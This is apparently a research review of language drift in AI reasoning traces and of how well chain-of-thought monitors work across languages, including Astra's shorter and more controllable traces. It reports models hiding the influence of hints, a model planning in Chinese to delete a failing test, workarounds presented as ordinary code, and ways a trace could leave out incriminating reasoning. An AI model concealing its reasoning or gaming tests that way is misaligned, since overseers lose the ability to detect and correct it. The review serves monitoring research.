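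The problem has not worsened with every new Claude model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a review of about 1.5 million training episodes that found none of the dense notation seen in Mythos 5. The closest cases were single tokens in a foreign script within otherwise coherent reasoning, and the final answers were clean. Unexpected language switching still occurred in training, and staff who tried the model reported occasional "glitchy" passages, often with a temporary change of language.

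Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which one AI model tests another in thousands of simulated situations and a third model rates the results. One rating covers illegible thinking, meaning text that is unlike human writing and hard to follow. Opus 5 had more of it than the older Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported slightly more illegible thinking in the new model than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. These ratings combine language switching with every other kind of obscurity, so they can't show whether switching became more or less common.

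### Why traces drift

Researchers disagree about why reasoning moves away from ordinary language. Some think this happens by default under outcome training, which rewards only the final answer. They argue that the need to be understood keeps human language stable, and that a model's private reasoning has no such need. On this view, traces stay readable mostly because developers intervene, whether or not they disclose it.

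DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides some of the best evidence that training can make a model's language drift. It learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples, and it mixed languages enough that DeepSeek rewarded its successor, R1, for keeping to one. Another example is OpenAI's o3, which became known for strings of misplaced English words such as "disclaim" and "illusions". Much of the repetition seems to have appeared during later safety training, but earlier versions of o3 had already begun to use ordinary words in unusual senses. Oh and colleagues also found that foreign characters became more common in the answers of OLMo and Qwen models over successive stages of training.

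Others attribute most of the drift to the text a model starts from and to particular choices in training. Developers often train a new model on the reasoning of an older one, so it can inherit the older model's habits. This would explain why strange reasoning is much more noticeable in some companies' models than in others of similar ability. The developers' own reports also fit this explanation, since they show a less steady rise than one would expect if better reasoning required stranger language. The non-Latin share was slightly lower in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5 before it jumped in GPT-5.3-Codex. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, yet its thinking is rated less illegible.

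Some of the odd text also looks like an imitation of people's notes. DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a penalty for long reasoning, shortens its writing as it works through a puzzle. It once abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", which saved no tokens because "Dog" is one token in the model's vocabulary and "Dg" is two. A person taking notes might do this, but a model inventing an efficient private code would be unlikely to. The Chinese words that appear in English reasoning also sometimes contain typing errors. One model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"), an easy mistake for people who type Chinese by its pronunciation, because 到 and 道 sound the same.

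These examples are good evidence against models inventing a new language. They are weaker evidence against gradual drift, since a model can begin with human shorthand and move further from ordinary writing as training continues. Human shorthand can also be unreadable to anyone but its author, so an obscure passage may be about as hard to monitor whether it is a new code or a bad imitation of someone's notes.

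The two explanations are also hard to separate because each can fit almost any model. Those who blame outcome training can explain a readable trace by suspecting that the developer put pressure on it, and those who blame starting data can explain a strange one by suspecting a poor start or a fault in training. The first suspicion has some basis, since the graders used to train several of Anthropic's models accidentally received the reasoning in some episodes. But pressure on a trace does not always make it clearer, as the repetition in o3 after safety training suggests. A fair test would start several copies of one model from different sets of reasoning examples, give them all the same outcome training, and count the foreign and unusual words at regular intervals. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that outcome training permits drift, and that how far a model drifts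 depends heavily on what else its developer does.

Outside researchers can read the full traces of open models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen's, but several leading developers hide the raw reasoning of their commercial models or show users only a summary. A summary written in fluent English would remove the language switches that researchers want to count. Developers sometimes give selected testers more access, as when Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute read the full reasoning of Opus 5 before its release. For most closed models, though, outside researchers have to rely on the counts and extracts that the developer publishes, and a few striking extracts can't show how common language mixing is.

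## Experiments that force reasoning into one language

Researchers test how controlling the reasoning language affects a model's answers by setting the language of the trace themselves. Some reward the model for using one language during training. Others ask for that language in the prompt, write the first words of the trace in it, or block tokens from other languages as the model writes. One method may reduce accuracy where another does not, because each also affects the model in ways unrelated to language.

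### Rewarding one language during training

The best-known language reward comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its R1 models. R1-Zero, whose traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, learned only from rewards for correct answers and for a fixed format. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the expected language / all words in the trace

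A 1,000-word trace that should be in English but contains 100 Chinese words therefore earns 0.9. DeepSeek adds this number directly to the other rewards. Its training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question 16 times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

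Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 attempts reach the right answer in the right format, only their language rewards differ, so language alone determines what the model learns from that question. Even small differences in language then have a strong effect, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation.

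DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the language consistency of the traces stable during training, whereas consistency declined without it. With the reward, the model scored about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* cites this loss as a sign that mixing languages helps models reason, but a slight loss on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence for that.

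R1 still sometimes mixes languages despite the reward, according to a press release on Nature Asia. In the bilingual study, which gave both models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, R1 switched language in 27.1% of its answers and R1-Zero in only 10.9%, contrary to DeepSeek's account. The researchers suspect that their use of greedy decoding explains the conflict. But R1 wrote a smaller share of its tokens in the other language (0.38%, compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero). A reward that counts words could produce this pattern, since a model can earn nearly all of it while making many brief switches.

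*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows more clearly what a model may lose when training holds it to one language. The researchers used GRPO to train three small models on grade-school mathematics problems in five languages, rewarding only correct answers. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B solved 53.8% of the Ukrainian problems and wrote 82.9% of its words in Ukrainian. Afterwards it solved 70.9%, but it had switched to English and wrote only 0.3% of its words in Ukrainian. Some of its early attempts probably happened to be in English and succeeded more often, so training reinforced them. At least in small models, rewarding only correct answers can cause language drift as well as allow it.

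The switch to English can't be the only source of the improvement. In Thai, the same model improved almost as much, from 58.3% to 74.6%, while still writing 84.1% of its words in Thai. The researchers link drift to a lack of training data in a language, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B kept to Ukrainian and drifted from Thai, the reverse of Llama. Harder problems also made drift more likely. Qwen kept to Korean when it trained on grade-school problems alone, but after the researchers added harder ones, the Korean share of its words fell from 94.0% to 14.5%.

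A language reward kept Llama's traces in Ukrainian but noticeably reduced the gain in accuracy. Less random sampling during training had a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1, 81.2% of the words stayed Ukrainian and accuracy rose to 65.6%, preserving about two-thirds of the original gain. On a harder test, this model solved 37.4% of problems, up from 35.6% before training, while the model that had switched to English solved 47.6%. Language may not explain the whole difference, because a lower temperature also gives the model fewer approaches to learn from.

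Zhang, Liang and colleagues also combine GRPO with a language-consistency reward in *Think Natively*, and report better consistency and accuracy in several languages. A developer can therefore improve both at once, but accuracy might have risen further without the language reward, as it did in Ukrainian.

### Asking for a language and starting the trace

Operators can also try to control a model after training. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four were DeepSeek models trained on R1's output, and two were Skywork models. The questions covered competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and grade-school mathematics (MGSM) in 11 languages.

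The researchers first told the models which language to think in. They then also prefilled the trace, writing its opening words and letting the model continue. The opening was a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of the language. The table gives percentages for the two largest models, averaged over every pairing of question language and requested thinking language.

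| Model and test | Traces in requested language, instruction only | With prefilled opening | Correct answers, instruction only | With prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 32B, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek 32B, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek 32B, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Skywork 32B, AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
| Skywork 32B, GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
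| Skywork 32B, MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

Prefilling a single sentence brought nearly all traces into the requested language, but it lowered the models' accuracy by about 7 to 15 percentage points on the two harder tests. On the grade-school problems, one model lost a few points and the other gained slightly.

Whether an instruction worked on its own had little to do with how common the language is. On AIME, DeepSeek's 32B model reasoned in Telugu on 96.7% of Telugu questions when the prompt asked for Telugu, but it reasoned in English on 96.7% of French questions when the prompt asked for French. When Japanese questions came with a request for Japanese, 80.2% of the reasoning was in Chinese, and native speakers confirmed that the language identifier had not confused the two. A Japanese-speaking reviewer who relied on the instruction would mostly have received Chinese. Requests for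 English almost always worked. The model always complied for ten of the question languages, and it complied 93.3% of the time for Chinese.

Qi and colleagues then trained DeepSeek's 7B model on 100 worked solutions in a single language. The table shows the results for Japanese, which has plenty of training data, and Telugu, which has much less. The figures are percentages, averaged over questions in all 11 languages.

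| Thinking language and test | Traces in that language, before | After | Correct answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, AIME | 41.5 | 76.4 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Telugu, AIME | 15.8 | 99.6 | 24.3 | 0.2 |
| Japanese, MGSM | 58.6 | 64.8 | 50.7 | 46.4 |
| Telugu, MGSM | 94.6 | 99.6 | 31.7 | 5.5 |

The extra training made the model use the language more often but reduced its accuracy further. On the grade-school problems, the model already thought in Telugu 94.6% of the time before this training, yet its accuracy fell from 31.7% to 5.5%. The training itself, rather than the move from English to Telugu, must have caused most of that loss, perhaps because of faults in the machine-translated solutions. With 250 solutions instead of 100, accuracy on AIME recovered to 9.0% in Japanese but stayed below 1% in Telugu.

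### Reasoning in French and in Swahili

A model may fail on a Swahili question because it misunderstands the question or because it reasons badly in Swahili. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) separate these causes by having models answer the same questions while reasoning in English and in the question's language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B-Base after fine-tuning on 20,000 English reasoning traces. On the English versions of the questions, the fine-tuned model scored 94.6% on MATH-500 and 42.3% on AIME.

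| Questions | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| French, MATH-500 | 94.4 | 89.2 |
| French, AIME | 45.7 | 31.0 |
| Swahili, MATH-500 | 71.4 | 21.2 |
| Swahili, AIME | 24.7 | 0.3 |

The model understood French questions about as well as English ones, so nearly all of its loss came from reasoning in French. On the Swahili version of MATH-500, it lost about 23 points even when it reasoned in English, and another 50 when it reasoned in Swahili.

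Larger models did not close the gap. With DeepSeek's 32B model, switching from English reasoning to the question's language lowered accuracy on AIME by 28.8% on average across nine languages. In all nine, the 32B model did no better than the 7B model working entirely in English. Broad multilingual training seems to help more than size. Google's Gemma 3 12B, which was pretrained on over 140 languages, scored 40.4% on MATH-500 when it reasoned in Swahili, almost twice Qwen's score, although it was much weaker than Qwen in English.

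Barua and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base for each language, using 1,000 reasoning traces translated into that language. When reasoning in Telugu, the Telugu copy scored 15.3% on AIME, compared with 3.3% for the copy fine-tuned on 20,000 English traces. When reasoning in French, the French copy scored slightly lower than the English one, at 29.0% compared with 31.0%. The Telugu result is much better than the near-total failure that Qi and colleagues saw. The starting model may account for the difference, since Barua and colleagues used a base model pretrained in 119 languages, while Qi and colleagues retrained a finished reasoning model.

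Forcing a model to reason in a language the monitor knows can also make the trace harder to read, because the model may produce more broken text. Barua and colleagues classified the errors of a 70B DeepSeek model and found that failures in producing text, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of errors when it reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the question's language.

How much accuracy a model loses when forced to reason in one language therefore depends heavily on the language. If the monitor reads English, the operator can usually ask for English reasoning with little or no loss. If the reviewers read only Swahili, it may be better to let the model reason in English and translate the trace.

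All of these experiments used open models from 2025 or earlier, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Prefilling only slightly reduced the larger models' accuracy on easy problems, so newer models would probably lose less on the same tests. They might still lose accuracy on problems that are hard for them.

### Whether mixing languages helps

If models do worse when confined to one language, mixing languages might help them reason. The bilingual study tests this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. On MATH-500, the model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts but in only 0.6% of its answers to English ones. The answers to Chinese prompts switched languages an average of 7.2 times, but only 4.3% of their tokens were in English.

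Most switches were short. Some were technical terms, such as "undefined", which takes one token in English and two in Chinese. Others were stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes the model changed language completely when it got stuck, and often it still failed to solve the problem. These complete switches matter most for monitoring because they happen when the model is struggling and may continue for many lines.

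The researchers trace the mixing to outcome training. On Chinese prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of answers, compared with 14.8% for the base model Qwen2.5-32B and 8.8% for its instruction-tuned version. The researchers call this conclusion preliminary because the models also differ in other ways.

They also examined successive versions of a much smaller model during this kind of training, using English problems. The share of mixed-language responses rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Mixed-language responses scored better than single-language ones up to step 800, but worse at step 1,200 (0.555 against 0.611). The paper nonetheless says that they consistently scored better, which would explain why training favoured them. An English prompt therefore does not guarantee an English trace, even though QwQ-32B-Preview almost always kept to English.

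To test whether mixing languages improves answers, the researchers blocked English tokens, but not mathematical notation, while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% by a statistically significant 5.6 points. But the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. They suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese about these problems but switches to English out of habit. Wang and colleagues also saw accuracy improve when they restricted the script.

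Even the drop on MATH-500 doesn't show that English helped the model think, because the constraint itself may lower accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. When a mask removes the token that the model was about to write, the model has to continue with a less likely one. That token may be an awkward word or may break up a standard phrase, and it affects the rest of the trace. A useful control would block equally likely Chinese words at a similar number of positions. If accuracy fell just as much, the disturbance would explain the result. If it hardly fell, the case for a benefit from English would be much stronger.

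The researchers found mixed effects when they analyzed single switches. At each chosen position, they compared a full answer that switched language with one that did not. The model made some of these switches itself, and the researchers forced the others. Of 2,670 switches on the entrance examination problems, about 76% made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 10% did the opposite. This analysis has the same weakness. Any small change to a long trace can alter the answer, so some of the helpful and harmful switches may have had little to do with language.

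If language switches affected accuracy only by chance, nobody could predict which ones would help. The researchers therefore trained a probe on the model's internal states to make that prediction. During decoding, they used the probe to block switches it predicted would be harmful and force ones it predicted would help. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the entrance examination problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points across five random splits of the data. On AIME, the gain of 3.3 points is one problem in 30. These gains suggest that some switches help, but they are small and cover only English and Chinese in one model, so they don't support a general claim that models need to mix languages to reason well.

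A probe that improves accuracy may also make monitoring harder. On the entrance examination problems, two-thirds of the probe's interventions promoted English, although the prompts were in Chinese. An operator who wants readable traces would have to weigh an accuracy gain of a few points against more frequent language switches.

### The risk of training on the trace

A language reward might also affect what a model reveals, because it acts on the trace and not only on the answer. This risk is clearest when training penalises content. If a developer penalised every mention of a shortcut in the trace, a model could avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, which would hide the shortcut from anyone monitoring the trace.

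A language reward applies to the wording of the trace, not its content, so a model can satisfy it by writing the same thought in the expected language, as the developer wants.

But DeepSeek's formula rewards translation and omission equally. If a trace has 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones, the model can raise its language reward from 0.9 to 1 by either translating the Chinese passage or deleting it. The reward for a correct answer discourages deletion only if the passage helps the model reach that answer. A remark about deleting a failing test, as in the billing program example, may not be needed to carry out the plan, so the model could omit it without losing reward.

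The pressure to omit things is probably weakest when a model already reasons mostly in the expected language, because few passages need to change. It may be stronger for Telugu or Swahili, because models are less able to express the same reasoning in those languages. This is speculation, since the experiments on language rewards measured language and accuracy, not omissions. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model on tasks with a known shortcut, giving only one of them a language reward, and counting how often each takes the shortcut without mentioning it.

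Until someone runs such a test, developers can avoid the risk by controlling language without rewarding or penalising the trace. An instruction or a prefilled opening creates no training incentive for the model to hide anything, though it may still change what the model writes. Translating the finished trace for the monitor leaves the reasoning unchanged, but makes the monitor depend on the quality of the translation.

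## Tests of reasoning monitors across languages

A monitor that reads reasoning traces can miss misbehaviour for three reasons. In the billing program example, the model planned in Chinese to delete a failing test, and a monitor that did not know Chinese could not read the plan. If the model had written only about the bug and deleted the test anyway, the trace would have been unfaithful, and knowing Chinese would not have helped. Even a monitor that could read the plan might have mistaken the deletion for routine tidying, which is a failure of detection. Studies often measure one of these failures and present the result as a finding about monitoring in general.

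The three combine roughly as follows:

recall = (share of harmful traces the monitor can read) × (share of those that reveal the harm) × (share of those the monitor flags)

In an invented example, 98% of harmful traces are readable, 50% of those reveal the harm, and the monitor flags 90% of those, so recall is 44%. Making every trace readable would raise recall only to 45%, while raising the share of revealing traces from 50% to 60% would raise it to 53%. Language control matters more if harmful traces often drift from the expected language, or if the other two shares are already high.

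### What the legibility score measures

Emmons and colleagues designed their legibility score, published in October 2025, as a cheap test for developers to run before releasing a model. A language model grades each trace on the assumption that the person who wrote the prompt will read it without a translation tool. A trace in a different language from the prompt therefore scores 0 out of 4, and one that mixes languages scores 2. The researchers suggest that a later version could allow any widely used language.

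For an operator whose monitor works best in English, the rule gives the wrong result. If a model reasons fully and clearly in English about a Chinese question, its trace scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A complete solution in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, could receive the same scores. The operator could not tell from these scores whether the trace suits the monitor or needs decoding first. Separate scores for matching the prompt's language and for clarity in the trace's own language would distinguish the two cases.

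The language rule hardly affected the published results. Emmons and colleagues graded five models on hard, mostly English benchmarks in mathematics, science and puzzles. Average legibility was 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B and above 99% for the other four. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that changed language, sometimes switching to Chinese. No trace scored below 2, so none of R1's traces was wholly in Chinese. R1 averaged 99.2%, so about 1.6% of its traces were mixed if every mixed trace scored 2 and R1 lost no points for anything else. When the researchers replaced the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, R1's average fell to 97.8% and Qwen3's to 93.6%, so differences of a few points may be due more to the grader than to the model.

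The researchers score only traces that end in a correct answer, because a model that fails a hard problem often writes confused reasoning. This keeps the score from measuring general ability, but it excludes cases where something led the model to a wrong answer. GPT-OSS 120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage on traces with correct answers, but it did badly in a test that covers only wrong answers.

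### Misleading hints in 13 languages

Onyame and colleagues tested 16 models from seven families in 13 languages by adding misleading hints to multiple-choice questions. In their examples, the correct answer is A and the hint points to C. A simple hint gives C directly. To follow a complex hint, the model has to number the options from A = 0 to D = 3, calculate (K + Q) mod 4 (the remainder when K + Q is divided by 4), and convert the result back to a letter.

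When a model chooses C, the researchers check whether its trace honestly shows that the hint caused the choice. They call the trace deceptive if it hides, distorts or rationalises the hint's influence:

deception rate = deceptive traces that end in C / all traces that end in C

The average rate was 95.9%. Fewer models chose C when the hints were complex, but the explanations from those that did still usually did not give the real reason.

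A monitor would not miss every case counted in this rate. Onyame and colleagues attribute 67% of the failures to invented procedures, in which the model discusses the hint openly but adjusts the calculation to reach C. In one example, Qwen3-32B works out from the chemistry that the answer is A. It then notes that the prompt doesn't define K or Q, sets both to 1, and gets 2, which stands for C. A monitor looking for the hint's influence would almost certainly notice this. In another example, GPT-OSS-120B calls the hint nonsense and settles on A in its trace, but then answers C. A monitor would need to see the answer as well as the trace to detect this contradiction.

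The researchers conclude that monitoring is fragile when the language changes. Their results would show that language is the cause only if the deception rate were clearly lower in English than in other languages. They report the strongest failures in languages with little training data, but also rates close to the maximum for most combinations of model and language. The average rate is 95.9%, so no language can exceed it by more than 4.1 points. In a hypothetical case where a model concealed a hint's influence 90% of the time in English and 97% in Swahili, a monitor would be seriously unreliable in both, and language would explain only a small part of the problem.

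Similar failures occur without any change of language. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot gave hints to 11 models from six families. The models unfaithfully followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate, but followed complex hints that require computation at close to the baseline rate. The complex hints in Onyame and colleagues' examples don't define K and Q, so a model can choose any values that give C and has no real calculation to write down. This may be why these hints exposed so much more unfaithfulness than Dhoot's.

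Models also don't always reason in the language of the question. Qi and colleagues found that a model may reason in English about a French question even when the prompt asks for French. A deception rate measured on Swahili questions therefore applies to Swahili traces only if the model reasoned in Swahili. To measure what monitors lose when a model drifts into another language, a study would have to label the language of each trace and compare traces in different languages on the same question.

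Language had a clearer effect on whether models could carry out the complex hint. In languages with little training data, fewer answers moved to C and more moved to the other wrong options, B and D, apparently because the models had more trouble following the procedure. The deception rate covers only answers of C, so it excludes the B and D answers.

Onyame and colleagues also report that models often favour the hinted answer within the first 15% of generation. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of A, B, C and D as GPT-OSS-120B wrote. With a simple hint, C (the hinted answer) dominated early in responses that ended in C. With a complex hint, A (the correct answer) sometimes rose first and C overtook it later. If the model chooses that early, much of its trace would be a justification written after the choice, whatever the language. But the prompt mentions C, which could raise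 its probability before the model has chosen. Even when the hint was simple and the response ended in A, the two letters sometimes stayed in competition. A more direct test would be to stop the model after 15% of its trace and make it answer.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace can also leave out the hint and still contain reasoning that the model used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues this by applying other faithfulness tests to traces that fail a hint test. One test replaces the trace with meaningless filler to see whether the model's prediction changes. If it does, the model was using the trace, even if the trace left out some of what influenced the prediction.

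Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran tests of this kind on grade-school mathematics in 11 languages. They used a prefilled opening to make open models reason in the language of the question. Then they changed a number in the last sentence of the trace and asked for the answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model answered with the wrong number they had inserted. "R1" marks smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

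| Model | English | French | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56 | 46 | 71 | 53 | 51 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12 | 46 | 59 | 60 | 40 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52 | 42 | 63 | 33 | 38 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24 | 34 | 7 | 53 | 49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. The results for R1-Qwen-32B fit this conclusion well, but the two smallest models in the table copied the wrong number more often in English than in French, and R1-Llama-70B copied it least often in Chinese. The model seems to matter at least as much as the language.

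A low figure doesn't prove that a model doesn't use its trace either. In English, Qwen3-32B almost never copied the wrong number, yet its accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the researchers removed the last third of the trace. It evidently used the trace and either detected the error or relied on other steps. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the problems may also have been in Qwen3's training data.

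Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, propose an explanation for the differences between languages. A model that can recall a fact in English can answer without its reasoning trace, but it may be unable to recall the same fact in Yoruba and so have to rely on the trace. The differences should therefore be larger for factual questions than for problems that require reasoning whatever the language.

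They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in eight languages. The questions covered knowledge, such as clinical facts and world religions, and reasoning, mostly mathematics and logic. The researchers replaced one word of each trace with its opposite and measured the fall in the log probability of the model's original answer:

Δ log p = log p(answer, original trace) − log p(answer, altered trace)

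On knowledge questions, the value exceeded 0.01 for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. That threshold is low, a relative fall of only about 1%, but changes of answer followed the same pattern. Among knowledge questions with valid responses in both languages, the altered word changed the answer in Yoruba but not in English 80 times, and the reverse happened 9 times. On reasoning questions the counts were much closer, at 73 for Yoruba only and 40 for English only.

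Evidence is mixed on whether lower confidence made the models' Yoruba answers easier to change. Resck and colleagues found that languages with lower average confidence showed greater reliance on the trace (a correlation of −0.97). Within each language, however, less confident answers relied on the trace no more than confident ones did. The evidence for languages with little data is also thin. Only 35% of the Yoruba responses were valid, compared with 97% in English. In stricter subsets of the data, the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank to between a quarter and a half of its original size and was mostly no longer significant.

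Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in the languages where developers test it least. This is consistent with the high deception rates that Onyame and colleagues found, because a Yoruba trace may contain the steps that led to the answer but leave out the hint that prompted them. That omission may be what matters for monitoring. Similarly, a bribed adviser's report may justify its recommendation step by step without mentioning the bribe.

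### The same reasoning in another language

To isolate the effect of language on a monitor, researchers would have to show it the same reasoning in several languages. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test, with a model as the reader instead of a monitor. They gave R1-Qwen-14B traces written in one language with the same questions in another language, and asked for the answers.

The quality of the trace mattered far more than the language of the question. The model answered 38% of the Telugu questions correctly with Telugu traces and 87% with Chinese traces. On the Chinese questions, it scored 40% with Telugu traces and 87% with Chinese traces.

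The researchers then translated the traces into English with Google Translate. If the model had struggled to read Swahili or Telugu, the translations should have raised its accuracy a lot. Averaged over questions in all 11 languages, translation raised accuracy with Swahili traces from about 31% to 32% and lowered it with Telugu traces from about 39% to 35%, so it did not fix the poor reasoning in the Telugu traces. Zhao and colleagues write that translation usually helped in both languages, but their figures show this only for Swahili.

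The small differences suggest that a model may read a language much better than it reasons in it, which would help multilingual monitors. But grade-school mathematics is an easy test of reading, because a trace often ends with the answer as a numeral, and a model can copy that without understanding the words around it. A monitor has to understand the sentence to recognise a plan to delete a failing test.

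Research on model judges, which grade other models' output, comes closer to a monitor's job. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives judges the same material in many languages, including answers to questions, summaries and dialogue, so that only the language varies. It measures consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

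A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports an average of about 0.3 in this experiment. That seems low for identical content, but the verdicts may still have agreed most of the time, because the judges saw only reference answers, which should nearly all count as correct. If a judge approved 95% of the answers in every language, chance agreement would already be 90.5%, and a kappa of 0.3 would mean that the verdicts agreed about 93% of the time. If it approved half of them, the same kappa would mean 65% agreement. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current models.

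The review also describes a comparison of a model's ratings with human ratings. Agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia when the model graded single answers, and in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi when it chose between two. A monitor could also be less reliable in some languages than in others, although judging the quality of an answer is a different task from noticing misbehaviour.

A direct test would start with English traces from tasks in which a model sometimes cheats and the researchers know when it did. Bilingual reviewers would check full translations into several languages, as well as versions in which only the incriminating sentence is translated. The researchers would run the same monitor on every version and compare its recall and false alarms. They should also include traces in which the model switched languages on its own, since translations are often tidier than the broken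 text models produce when they do this.

If a monitor's recall fell in some languages, an operator could translate traces before monitoring them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes using a separate model to turn drifted or illegible reasoning into ordinary text, possibly only in high-risk situations to save money. This could make a Chinese passage readable to an English monitor, but it could not restore a reason that the model never wrote down.

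### Short traces from GPT-6 Astra

Reasons missing from traces became a more pressing problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in how well monitors can detect the model's behaviour from its traces. OpenAI attributes the decrease to Astra writing shorter traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaving them empty or nearly empty. Language drift is not part of its explanation.

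OpenAI used tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. A second model, the monitor, reads what the first model wrote and answers a question about what it did. The question may be whether a change to the task, such as a hint, influenced the first model's answer, which steps that model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether its output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

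At medium reasoning effort, monitors that saw only the traces scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol in almost every test. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. The gap remained in two tests, one about destructive actions and the other about health questions that include a patient's opinion. In these, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra gave in its traces seemed independent of that information. In its short traces on a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint.

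A monitor could understand every word of such a trace and still misjudge it. On Emmons and colleagues' scale, a brief trace in clear English can get full marks for legibility, and missing reasoning would lower only the coverage score. One of their examples, a correct solution that says only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5", scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

OpenAI attributes the change to a weaker tendency to write out reasoning and less need to do so. Korbak and colleagues described these two factors in 2025 as propensity and necessity. When OpenAI prevents Astra from reasoning before it acts, the model can do many more tasks than earlier models could. A monitor that reads traces has less reasoning to examine on those tasks, whatever language the model tends to use.

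Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, although less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. A model that misbehaves less often may still be harder to catch when it does, and earlier findings that reading traces is far more effective than reading actions alone may apply less well to such a model.

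### When obedience makes a trace less trustworthy

Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 reasoning models followed such instructions in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Each test pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction, such as to write the trace only in lowercase, avoid certain words or add a word to each sentence. OpenAI considered the low scores reassuring, because a model that can't reshape its trace on request probably can't reshape it to mislead a monitor.

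The September system card confirms a large increase. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control, so these figures are not rates for all traces. The cause is unknown, though OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces in training. In an earlier experiment with an OLMo model, control over the trace fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, but in Astra it rose.

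Operators who want to choose the reasoning language need a model that reasons in English when told to. But a model that follows instructions about its trace may also follow a user's instruction to make the trace less informative. It could also use the same ability to pursue a goal of its own.

Obeying an instruction to reason in English may be partly separate from obeying one to avoid a subject, because only the second restricts the content of the reasoning. None of the test instructions OpenAI gives as examples concerns the choice of language, so the jump to 60.9% doesn't show that Astra would keep to English more reliably than its predecessors.

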